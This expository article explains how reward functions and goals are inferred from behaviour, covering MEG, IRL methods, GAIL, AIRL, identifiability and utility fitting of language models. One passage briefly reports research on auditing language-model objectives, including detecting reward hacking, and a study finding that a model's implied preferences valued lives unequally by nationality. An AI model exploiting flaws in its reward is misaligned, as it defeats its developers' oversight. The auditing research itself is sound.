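Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the difference of 0.19 is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the score, because halving β gives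 the same policy. MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, whether they are good or bad.

If the reward is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of rewards, and the reward for copying the policy could again give every deterministic policy the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues deal with this by penalising longer descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the reward may depend on, for example to the states the system reaches but not its actions, and this choice largely determines the result. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal very little, because the text is the model's action.

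MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge and a goal in the corner. MEG fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy scored lower on the true reward, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score over all rewards stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal square and a narrower reward explained that well. The best-fitting goal was therefore not the one the policy was optimised for. MEG also measures prediction only in the situations the system meets, a weakness Kenton and colleagues found in compression. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those on the mouse could distinguish true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

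### How people explain each other

People seem to take the intentional stance without effort, and psychologists have compared their judgements with those of IRL models. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people short animations of a figure moving around an enclosure with three marked goals and an obstacle, which in some animations had a gap to pass through. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then calculated the same probabilities from a model in which the figure plans a route to its goal and sometimes errs:

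$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal})$$

The model's probabilities correlated above 0.9 with people's average ratings when the model allowed the figure to change its goal along the way. A version with one fixed goal did worse, as did a simple rule based on which goal the figure was moving towards, which didn't account for planning around obstacles. In a second experiment, participants saw more of the path and then judged what the goal had been earlier, and the model with changing goals again matched their judgements best. Orseau and colleagues took the idea of changing goals from this work.

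People's judgements in these experiments agree closely with inverse planning in very simple scenes, but this does not show that people carry out the calculation. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) extends the idea to theory of mind in general, the ability to reason about what other people think and want. On this account, we predict what others will do by running a model of a reward-seeking agent, and we infer what they think and want by inverting that model.

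Inferring rewards from behaviour requires inferring beliefs too. Someone who walks to a café that closed last week probably wants coffee and doesn't know about the closure. An observer who assumed she knew would have to conclude that she wanted to visit a closed café. IRL methods are usually given the environment's dynamics and infer only the reward. McGregor and colleagues consider the agent's goal and its apparent beliefs about the environment together, and many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour.

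### Requirements that no reward can express

For any single policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, but a requirement may allow several policies and rule out others. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some requirements of this kind cannot be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action (or the next state).

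Their central example has two states and two actions. For a concrete version, imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms forever and plays either music or news in each. The owner wants the rooms to differ but doesn't mind which gets the music. So "music, news" and "news, music" are acceptable, while "music, music" and "news, news" are not. If the robot earns m₁ or n₁ in the first room and m₂ or n₂ in the second, the value of "music, news" is

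$$V_{mn} = \frac{m_1 + \gamma\, n_2}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

and the other three values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

$$V_{mn} + V_{nm} = V_{mm} + V_{nn}$$

because both sides contain each of the four rewards once. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger, so no choice of rewards can express what the owner wants.

Suppose we apply IRL to robots that obey the owner, some playing "music, news" and some "news, music". Only a reward that is equal for music and news in both rooms makes both policies optimal. A learner with that reward would predict that half of all robots play the same thing in both rooms, but none do. The problem goes away if the state includes what the robot played in the other room. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards that depend on arbitrary histories are hard to learn, because the number of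 possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

To see how common such failures are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, no reward fitted some of the sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble real tasks, so this doesn't show how often real tasks fail. Some failures are also harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case from the same work in which the good and bad policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made up of several numbers instead of one can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

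Another theorem by Abel and colleagues shows that rewards are not always portable between environments. Some requirements can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them. For these requirements, a designer or an IRL method would need a separate reward for each environment.

### Rewards and utilities of language models

Language models are a natural place to apply these ideas, because developers train many of them on a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model*, a network usually trained on human comparisons, scores the language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such a reward from the trained model's outputs. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters,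 to write less toxic text. They then used IRL to look for a reward that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from before the training.

The recovered rewards were tested on 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, and classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the smaller model with the recovered reward, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% under the original reward. Neither reward made much difference for the larger model.

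This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The researchers chose to look for toxicity and gave the method examples already sorted into good and bad, so an ordinary toxicity classifier might have done as well. Finding an objective that nobody suspects is harder, and more recent methods come closer to doing so. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the examples that the recovered reward gets wrong or can barely separate. Because several rewards can fit equally well, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible objectives and uses it to flag prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. *IR³* (2026) breaks the recovered reward into features and looks for those linked to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

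Other researchers leave the training reward aside and ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

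$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

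One of their tests used the distinction between reward and value. They described 20 small processes in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of all four situations were closer to a value function derived from rewards on the endings alone, as if the models valued the starting situations for what they led to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. This is better evidence than a good fit to a list of choices, because the reward hypothesis could have failed the test.

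Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether it extends to new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. However, the standard is strict, because each choice rate comes from 20 trials and a single changed answer can create a reversal.

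Noise of that kind can't explain the results in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). If a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and it tends to choose A over B and B over C, then it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models violated this rule too often and by too much for any single ranking to explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, with one applying on each occasion, often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma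 4 31B needed only one ranking for these dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Orseau and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting the triangle change its goal.

Numerical judgements have a similar problem. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relations of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. Their models were estimating what a person would want, though, not stating preferences of their own.

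A utility function can still be a good approximation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted one to the choices of seven recent models in each of four domains, and it predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then tested whether the same utilities predicted the quality of the models' work. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The promised outcome was one the model ranked high in one version and low in the other. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

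The models could write better or worse when the prompt gave them other reasons to. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary entries, and entries whose success would fund something harmful won only 40.5% against entries with no sponsor. The task could therefore detect a difference, but the fitted utilities did not produce one. The utilities do seem to predict some behaviour outside the forced choices. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of free-form answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire. But the models still only had to pick an outcome in those questions, whereas in the writing tasks they had to work towards one.

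## How is a reward function worked out from behaviour?

When researchers fit utilities to a language model, the model chooses directly between outcomes. A delivery robot chooses only moves, and the value of a move depends on rewards that may come several rooms later. An IRL method therefore has to use the dynamics to trace later rewards back to earlier moves. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the method also has to choose among them, and it can do this by preferring simpler ones.

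### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell begin with the easiest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy π, and assumes that π is optimal. Write the rewards of all the states as a list R, and let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives

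$$V = (I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R$$

where I is the identity matrix. With the policy fixed, every value is a weighted sum of rewards.

The policy is optimal if no single change of action would improve it in any state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities when the agent takes action a. The agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next, so only the value of the next state matters, and the policy's action must lead to at least as high a value on average as any other action. Hence π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

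$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

in every state. Each state contributes one inequality for each action that the demonstrator doesn't take there.

In the mailroom, the delivery robot goes to the north corridor instead of the lobby. Writing r for the reward of each room, the north corridor is worth r_north + 0.9 r_east + 0.81 r_office and the lobby is worth r_lobby + 0.9 r_office. The inequality is therefore

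$$r_{\text{north}} + 0.9\, r_{\text{east}} - r_{\text{lobby}} \;\ge\; 0.09\, r_{\text{office}}$$

If the corridors have zero reward and the office has 10, the lobby penalty must be at least 0.9, as before.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities because both sides are then zero. Any reward that is the same in every state also satisfies them. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the zero reward degenerate because it fits every other policy just as well.

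Ng and Russell use two criteria to pick a more informative reward. The first is the *margin*, the difference in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best action, added up over all states. The second is a penalty on the total size of the rewards. Together they give the problem

$$\max_{R}\; \sum_{s}\Big( E[V(s') \mid s, \pi(s)] - \max_{a \neq \pi(s)} E[V(s') \mid s, a] \Big) - \lambda \sum_{s} |R(s)|$$

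subject to the inequalities above and to a limit on the size of each reward, without which the learner could widen the margin for ever by multiplying all the rewards. Here s′ is the next state. The sum of absolute values is the *L1 norm*, and it favours rewards that are non-zero in few states. A unit of reward costs λ wherever the learner puts it, so it is worth putting only where it adds more than λ to the margins.

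The problem is a linear program with an L1 penalty weighted by λ, which standard software solves reliably. If λ is large enough, the best reward is zero everywhere, so Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, search for a λ just below that level to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. In a 16 by 16 grid with λ set to 2, their version took 1.65 seconds, and the optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states.

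A sparse reward can still fail to explain the behaviour. Each room in the robot's building, apart from the office, has two doors. With rewards limited to the range from −10 to 10 and λ = 1.5, the best solution is −10 for the mailroom and 0 everywhere else. The mailroom penalty widens the margin in both the north corridor and the lobby, because each has a door back to the mailroom. The total margin is 20, compared with 7.42 for the true reward. But this reward makes the lobby route exactly as good as the corridor route, so it doesn't explain why the robot avoids the lobby. Other values of λ give more rooms nonzero rewards but leave the same tie, because the objective adds up the margins, and a large margin in another room can make up for a margin of zero in the mailroom.

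If the demonstrator makes mistakes, there may also be no useful reward that satisfies every inequality. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out one remedy, which is to let the solution break an inequality but add a penalty when it does. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker consider a demonstrator that pursues several goals in turn, such as the snake in the video game, which heads for a new piece of food each time it eats. They split the recorded behaviour wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each segment.

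### Matching features instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng work from trajectories instead of a whole policy, and compare the totals along them. With the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), they define the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

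Since the weights don't change over time, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). A learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the observed trajectories.

The method starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is small enough.

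For the delivery robot, take two features that mark whether it is in the office and whether it is in the lobby. The demonstrator takes the corridors, so μ_E = (0.729, 0). If the learner starts with the lobby route, the method runs as follows:

| Round | Office weight | Lobby weight | Policy | Feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | through the lobby | (0.81, 0.9) |
| 1 | −0.09 | −1.00 | back and forth in the corridors | (0, 0) |
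| 2 | 0.74 | −0.67 | corridors to the office | (0.729, 0) |

In the first round, the learner can compare the demonstrator's route only with the lobby route. The lobby route reaches the office sooner and so collects slightly more of the office feature, which makes the office look slightly bad. The resulting policy never delivers anything. In the second round, comparing the demonstrator with this policy shows that the office must be good. The new policy matches the demonstrator, so the method stops.

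The weights it ends with are not the true ones. If we rescale them so that a delivery is worth 10, the lobby penalty is 9 instead of 2. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the true reward, but they prove that the policy will be nearly as good as the demonstrator's anyway. If the feature expectations differ by at most ε, then for any true weights w* of length at most 1,

$$|w^{*}\!\cdot \mu(\pi) - w^{*}\!\cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^{*}\|\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

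Two policies that collect the same features have the same value under every possible weighting, so the learner needn't know which weighting is right. To get near μ_E, it may have to mix several of its policies, by choosing one at random at the start of each run. (If the features leave out something that affects the reward, the loss also grows with the largest error this causes.)

With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrated trajectories to guarantee, with 95% probability, a loss of at most a tenth of the highest possible value. In practice, far fewer may be enough. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulated car, for two minutes each, and the method found a policy that visibly imitated each one. For a careful driver, the chosen weights were −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for leaving the road on the left and 0.032 for the right-hand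 lane. For a driver who tried to hit other cars, the weight for a collision was +0.234.

This method's preference for simplicity comes mostly from the features, because somebody has reduced the road to 15 quantities before learning starts. The limit on the length of w keeps the weights small but, unlike the L1 penalty, doesn't tend to set most of them to zero.

Matching a demonstrator also means matching the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this limit by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst relative to the demonstrator:

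$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w}\; \left[\, w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E \,\right]$$

The opponent may only use weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the designer must define each feature so that more of it is better. Suppose a demonstrator walks to the north corridor, back to the mailroom, and then delivers the parcel through the corridors. A policy that delivers it directly collects more of the office feature and the same amount of the lobby feature, so it is better whichever weights the opponent picks. The learner can therefore drop the detour. The method also needs fewer rounds of planning, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

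### A probability for every reward

The methods so far return one reward or one policy, with no measure of how far the evidence supports it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability for every reward function instead. They assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so that

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,b,R)}}$$

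where Q*(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α is a number that expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. The probability of a set of observations is the product over all the observed actions. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(\text{observations} \mid R)\; P(R)$$

where P(R), the *prior*, is the probability of the reward function before the learner has seen anything.

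Suppose the learner thinks the lobby penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and sees the robot turn north from the mailroom once. If the penalty is 2, turning north has a value of 7.29 and the other move 6.3, so with α = 1 the robot turns north with probability 0.73. If the penalty is 0, the values are 7.29 and 8.1, and the probability is 0.31. The learner's probability that the penalty is 2 therefore rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.31), or about 0.70. After five such turns it is 0.99.

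If the learner also allowed a penalty of 20, that would fit even better, because it makes the turn north almost certain. A larger penalty always fits the observations better, so the prior has to limit its size. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A *Laplacian* prior, which makes a reward exponentially less probable the further it is from zero, suits tasks in which most states hardly matter. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior that makes rewards near either end of the range more probable. In an adventure game, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, so the prior can link those rewards.

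Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The logarithm of this prior is minus the sum of the absolute rewards, times a constant, which is the L1 penalty again. In terms of description length, the most probable reward is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the reward and then the behaviour given that reward. The learner's prior therefore determines which rewards count as simple.

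The most probable reward may be a poor summary, because several quite different rewards can be almost as probable. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that has to act does best by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward. After one observed turn north, the average penalty is about 1.4, which is more than 0.9, so the learner should take the corridors too.

Nobody can list all possible reward functions, so the method samples them. It starts with a random reward function, proposes a small change to one state's reward, and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new function is relative to the old one. Over many steps, it visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. Each step requires the optimal values for a new reward function, but a small change seldom alters the optimal policy much, so the method can compute them starting from the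 previous policy.

### Maximum entropy

The best-known probabilistic method assigns probabilities to whole routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner should match the demonstrator's features. Many different mixtures of routes do so, and some favour particular routes for no reason that the features can explain. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the most random one that still matches. If the dynamics are deterministic, it has the form

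$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta}}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where ζ is a route, f_ζ is the total of each feature along it, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with the same reward have the same probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

The learner looks for the weights that make the observed routes most probable. The slope of the average log-probability L with respect to the weights is

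$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_{\zeta}$$

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average total of each feature. In words, it is the demonstrator's features minus the model's features. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the learner raises its weight, and it lowers the weight in the opposite case. The function has a single peak, where the two are equal.

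One update is short enough to do by hand. Suppose there are two routes, the demonstrator goes through the lobby in one run out of ten, and the only feature is the number of visits to the lobby. With a starting weight of 0, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5. The slope is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so a step of size 1 changes the weight to −0.4. The model's probability for the lobby is now

$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4} + 1} = 0.40$$

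and the next slope is −0.30. The updates continue until the weight is −2.2, where the model also goes through the lobby in one run out of ten.

We can add a second feature, the number of moves. The corridor route takes three moves and the lobby route two, so the demonstrator averages 2.9 while the model starts at 2.5. The slope for moves is +0.4, the opposite of the slope for the lobby, and the learner ends with a weight of −1.1 for the lobby and +1.1 for each move. The learned reward therefore penalises the lobby and also favours longer routes. However many times the robot repeats these two routes, the data can't show whether it is avoiding the lobby, preferring more moves, or both.

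If the demonstrator never enters the lobby, the lobby's weight falls without limit, because no finite penalty reduces the model's probability of entering it to exactly zero. Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring the model to match the demonstrator's averages only to within some error, since averages over a few runs are only estimates. Allowing for this error is mathematically the same as adding an L1 penalty to the weights, with a larger penalty for features whose averages are more uncertain. A preference for sparse rewards therefore follows from having limited evidence.

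A model that assigns probabilities to actions can give a route a different probability from one that assigns them to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first two share their first stretch of road. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the third route has probability 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each. The maximum entropy model gives each route 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven result as a flaw because routes with the same reward should be equally likely. They also object that the best route may not be the most probable one when probabilities are assigned to actions.

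The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't list them all. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination. For each state, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes from that state to the destination. These sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the starting point then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is all that is needed to calculate the slope.

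They used the method on about 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the 22 features were counts such as miles of motorway and hard left turns. In the fitted model, a driver's choices across the whole city depend on little more than 22 weights. The model also predicted unseen trips better than a rule that always picked the fastest route. This is the kind of compactness Ng and Russell had in mind, although the 22 weights leave out the map and the planner, as in the maze example.

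When actions have random results, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Without this approximation, the method can treat a lucky outcome as if the demonstrator had chosen it, because it assigns probabilities to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*, in which each action depends only on what the demonstrator could know at the time.

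### Neural and adversarial methods

All these methods can use a neural network in place of the weighted sum. In the maximum entropy method, for example, training adjusts the network's parameters by backpropagation to raise the reward in states the demonstrator visits more often than the model does and lower it in states the demonstrator visits less often. But each small change to the network requires a new round of planning, which takes too long in a large environment.

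Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids this by training two networks together, the learner's policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner's reward is high when this probability is high. After each small improvement in the policy, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour.

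If ρ_E(s, a) and ρ_π(s, a) are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner take action a in state s, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

The demonstrator in the earlier example enters the lobby in one run out of ten. If the learner enters it in half of its runs, D is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for the move into the lobby and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for the move north. The learner therefore gets more reward for going north and starts to go north more often. If it stops entering the lobby, D for that move rises to 1 and the learner gets a high reward for entering it again. When it enters the lobby in exactly one run out of ten, as the demonstrator does, D is 0.5 for both moves.

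At that point the learner gets the same reward for everything it does, and any policy is optimal for a constant reward. GAIL therefore ends with a good policy but no usable reward, because the discriminator only measured how the learner's current behaviour differed from the demonstrator's. In practice, training stops before the discriminator's output is completely constant, but the remaining variation reflects the last differences between learner and demonstrator and would be a poor guide for a new robot.

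GAIL resembles the earlier methods. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes imitation as a zero-sum game between an imitator and a classifier whose task is to detect it, and treats Abbeel and Ng's method as one way of playing this game. In each round of their method, the weights act as a simple classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. The classifier must account for all the earlier policies, because if it responds only to the latest one, the two players may cycle through the same strategies.

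Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine changed the discriminator in 2018 so that a reward would survive training. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the program already knows, and f is the part that the network learns. When training ends and D is 0.5 everywhere, f must equal log π(a | s). For the two-route example, that is log 0.9 = −0.1 for going north and log 0.1 = −2.3 for the lobby. The difference of 2.2 is the same as the maximum entropy method found.

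This f does not go flat, but it is little more than a record of the policy, like the reward for copying that any behaviour allows. It also depends on the dynamics, because a move north is good only if the corridor leads somewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two networks:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The network h can learn how promising each state is under the current dynamics, which leaves g to represent the reward itself. g provably recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are linked in a suitable way. Outside these conditions, g is not guaranteed to recover the true reward.

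Neither method explicitly favours short rewards. GAIL's discriminator can be any function the network can learn. AIRL makes g depend only on the state, which rules out the reward for copying actions, but g can still be as irregular as the network allows.

### What the methods cost

Most of the computing time goes into planning. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments solved an MDP in each of 30 rounds, and a Bayesian sampler may need thousands of solutions. One way round this is to sample values instead of rewards. Getting from a reward to the optimal values means solving Bellman's equation, but getting back takes one subtraction:

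$$R(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^{*}(s',b)$$

For example, the lobby has a value of 7 and leads to an office with a value of 10, so the lobby's reward is 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this calculation in a sampler called ValueWalk, which can also handle continuous states. GAIL and AIRL instead save time by improving the policy a little between updates, without fully solving the problem for any one reward.

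The earlier methods also require the dynamics to be known. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014) extend the probabilistic approach to unknown dynamics. To keep the calculation manageable, they estimate only the most probable reward function instead of the full distribution over rewards. GAIL and AIRL need no model of the dynamics either, but the learner must try out its policy many times, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous in a car.

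The list of features has been the hardest requirement to remove. If the list omits the distance to the car behind, no choice of weights will produce a good merge. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features and penalises complexity, so that the function is only as complex as the demonstrations require, but somebody still has to choose the features. Deep networks can work from raw input such as camera images, but the reward then loses its compactness, which was the original reason for using one. A reward stored in a million-parameter network takes as many bits as a policy stored in a network of the same size, so any advantage must come from the reward being easier to learn or to reuse elsewhere.

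## Does behaviour single out one reward function?

Many reward functions would fit the delivery robot's behaviour even if an observer knew its complete policy, including what it would do in rooms it never enters, and the exact rule by which it turns rewards into moves. More data or a better model of the robot couldn't narrow the choice.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

A reward of zero everywhere always fits, as Ng and Russell's inequalities showed. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also makes no difference. The robot takes the corridors whether a delivery is worth 10 and the lobby −2, or 1,000 and −200. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward has no effect either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare such changes to counting in cents instead of dollars. Rewards of 1, 2, 3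 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whatever the environment. (If the run can end, a constant does matter, because a bonus for every step is a reason to delay.)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*. For each move, add the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

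$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. For the robot, let the potentials be 1 for the mailroom, 4 for the north corridor, 6 for the east corridor, 5 for the lobby and 0 for the office. If each room's own reward counts when the robot leaves it, the moves on the two routes earn the following:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
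| Mailroom to north corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 1 | 2.6 |
| North corridor to east corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 | 1.4 |
| East corridor to office | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 | −6 |
| Mailroom to lobby | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 1 | 3.5 |
| Lobby to office | −2 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −7 |

The reward for reaching the office is still 10. The corridor route is now worth 2.6 + 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 10 = 6.29, and the lobby route is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 10 = 5.3. Before shaping they were worth 7.29 and 6.3, so each has lost 1, the potential of the mailroom. The other potentials cancel. For example, the robot gains 0.9 × 4 on entering the north corridor and loses 4 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 4. The corridor route is therefore still better by 0.99, even though the shaped reward is higher for stepping into the lobby than for stepping into the north corridor. Someone who read the shaped reward as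 a list of the robot's likes and dislikes would wrongly conclude that it prefers the lobby.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains in the reward when the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model. They prove that for any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed policy. For example, in a building of 1,000 rooms with four doors each, a reward for every room and door consists of 4,000 numbers. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities per room, since the four must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers free, one for each room's value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. With fixed dynamics, the only freedom is potential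 shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

### Why mistakes are informative

An optimal demonstrator shows which action is best but not by how much. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe exactly which reward functions fit such behaviour. The states can take any values, as long as the demonstrator's actions achieve them and every other action falls short, by any amount. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, each shortfall must also be the same as under the original reward function, which excludes scaling and leaves little except potential shaping.

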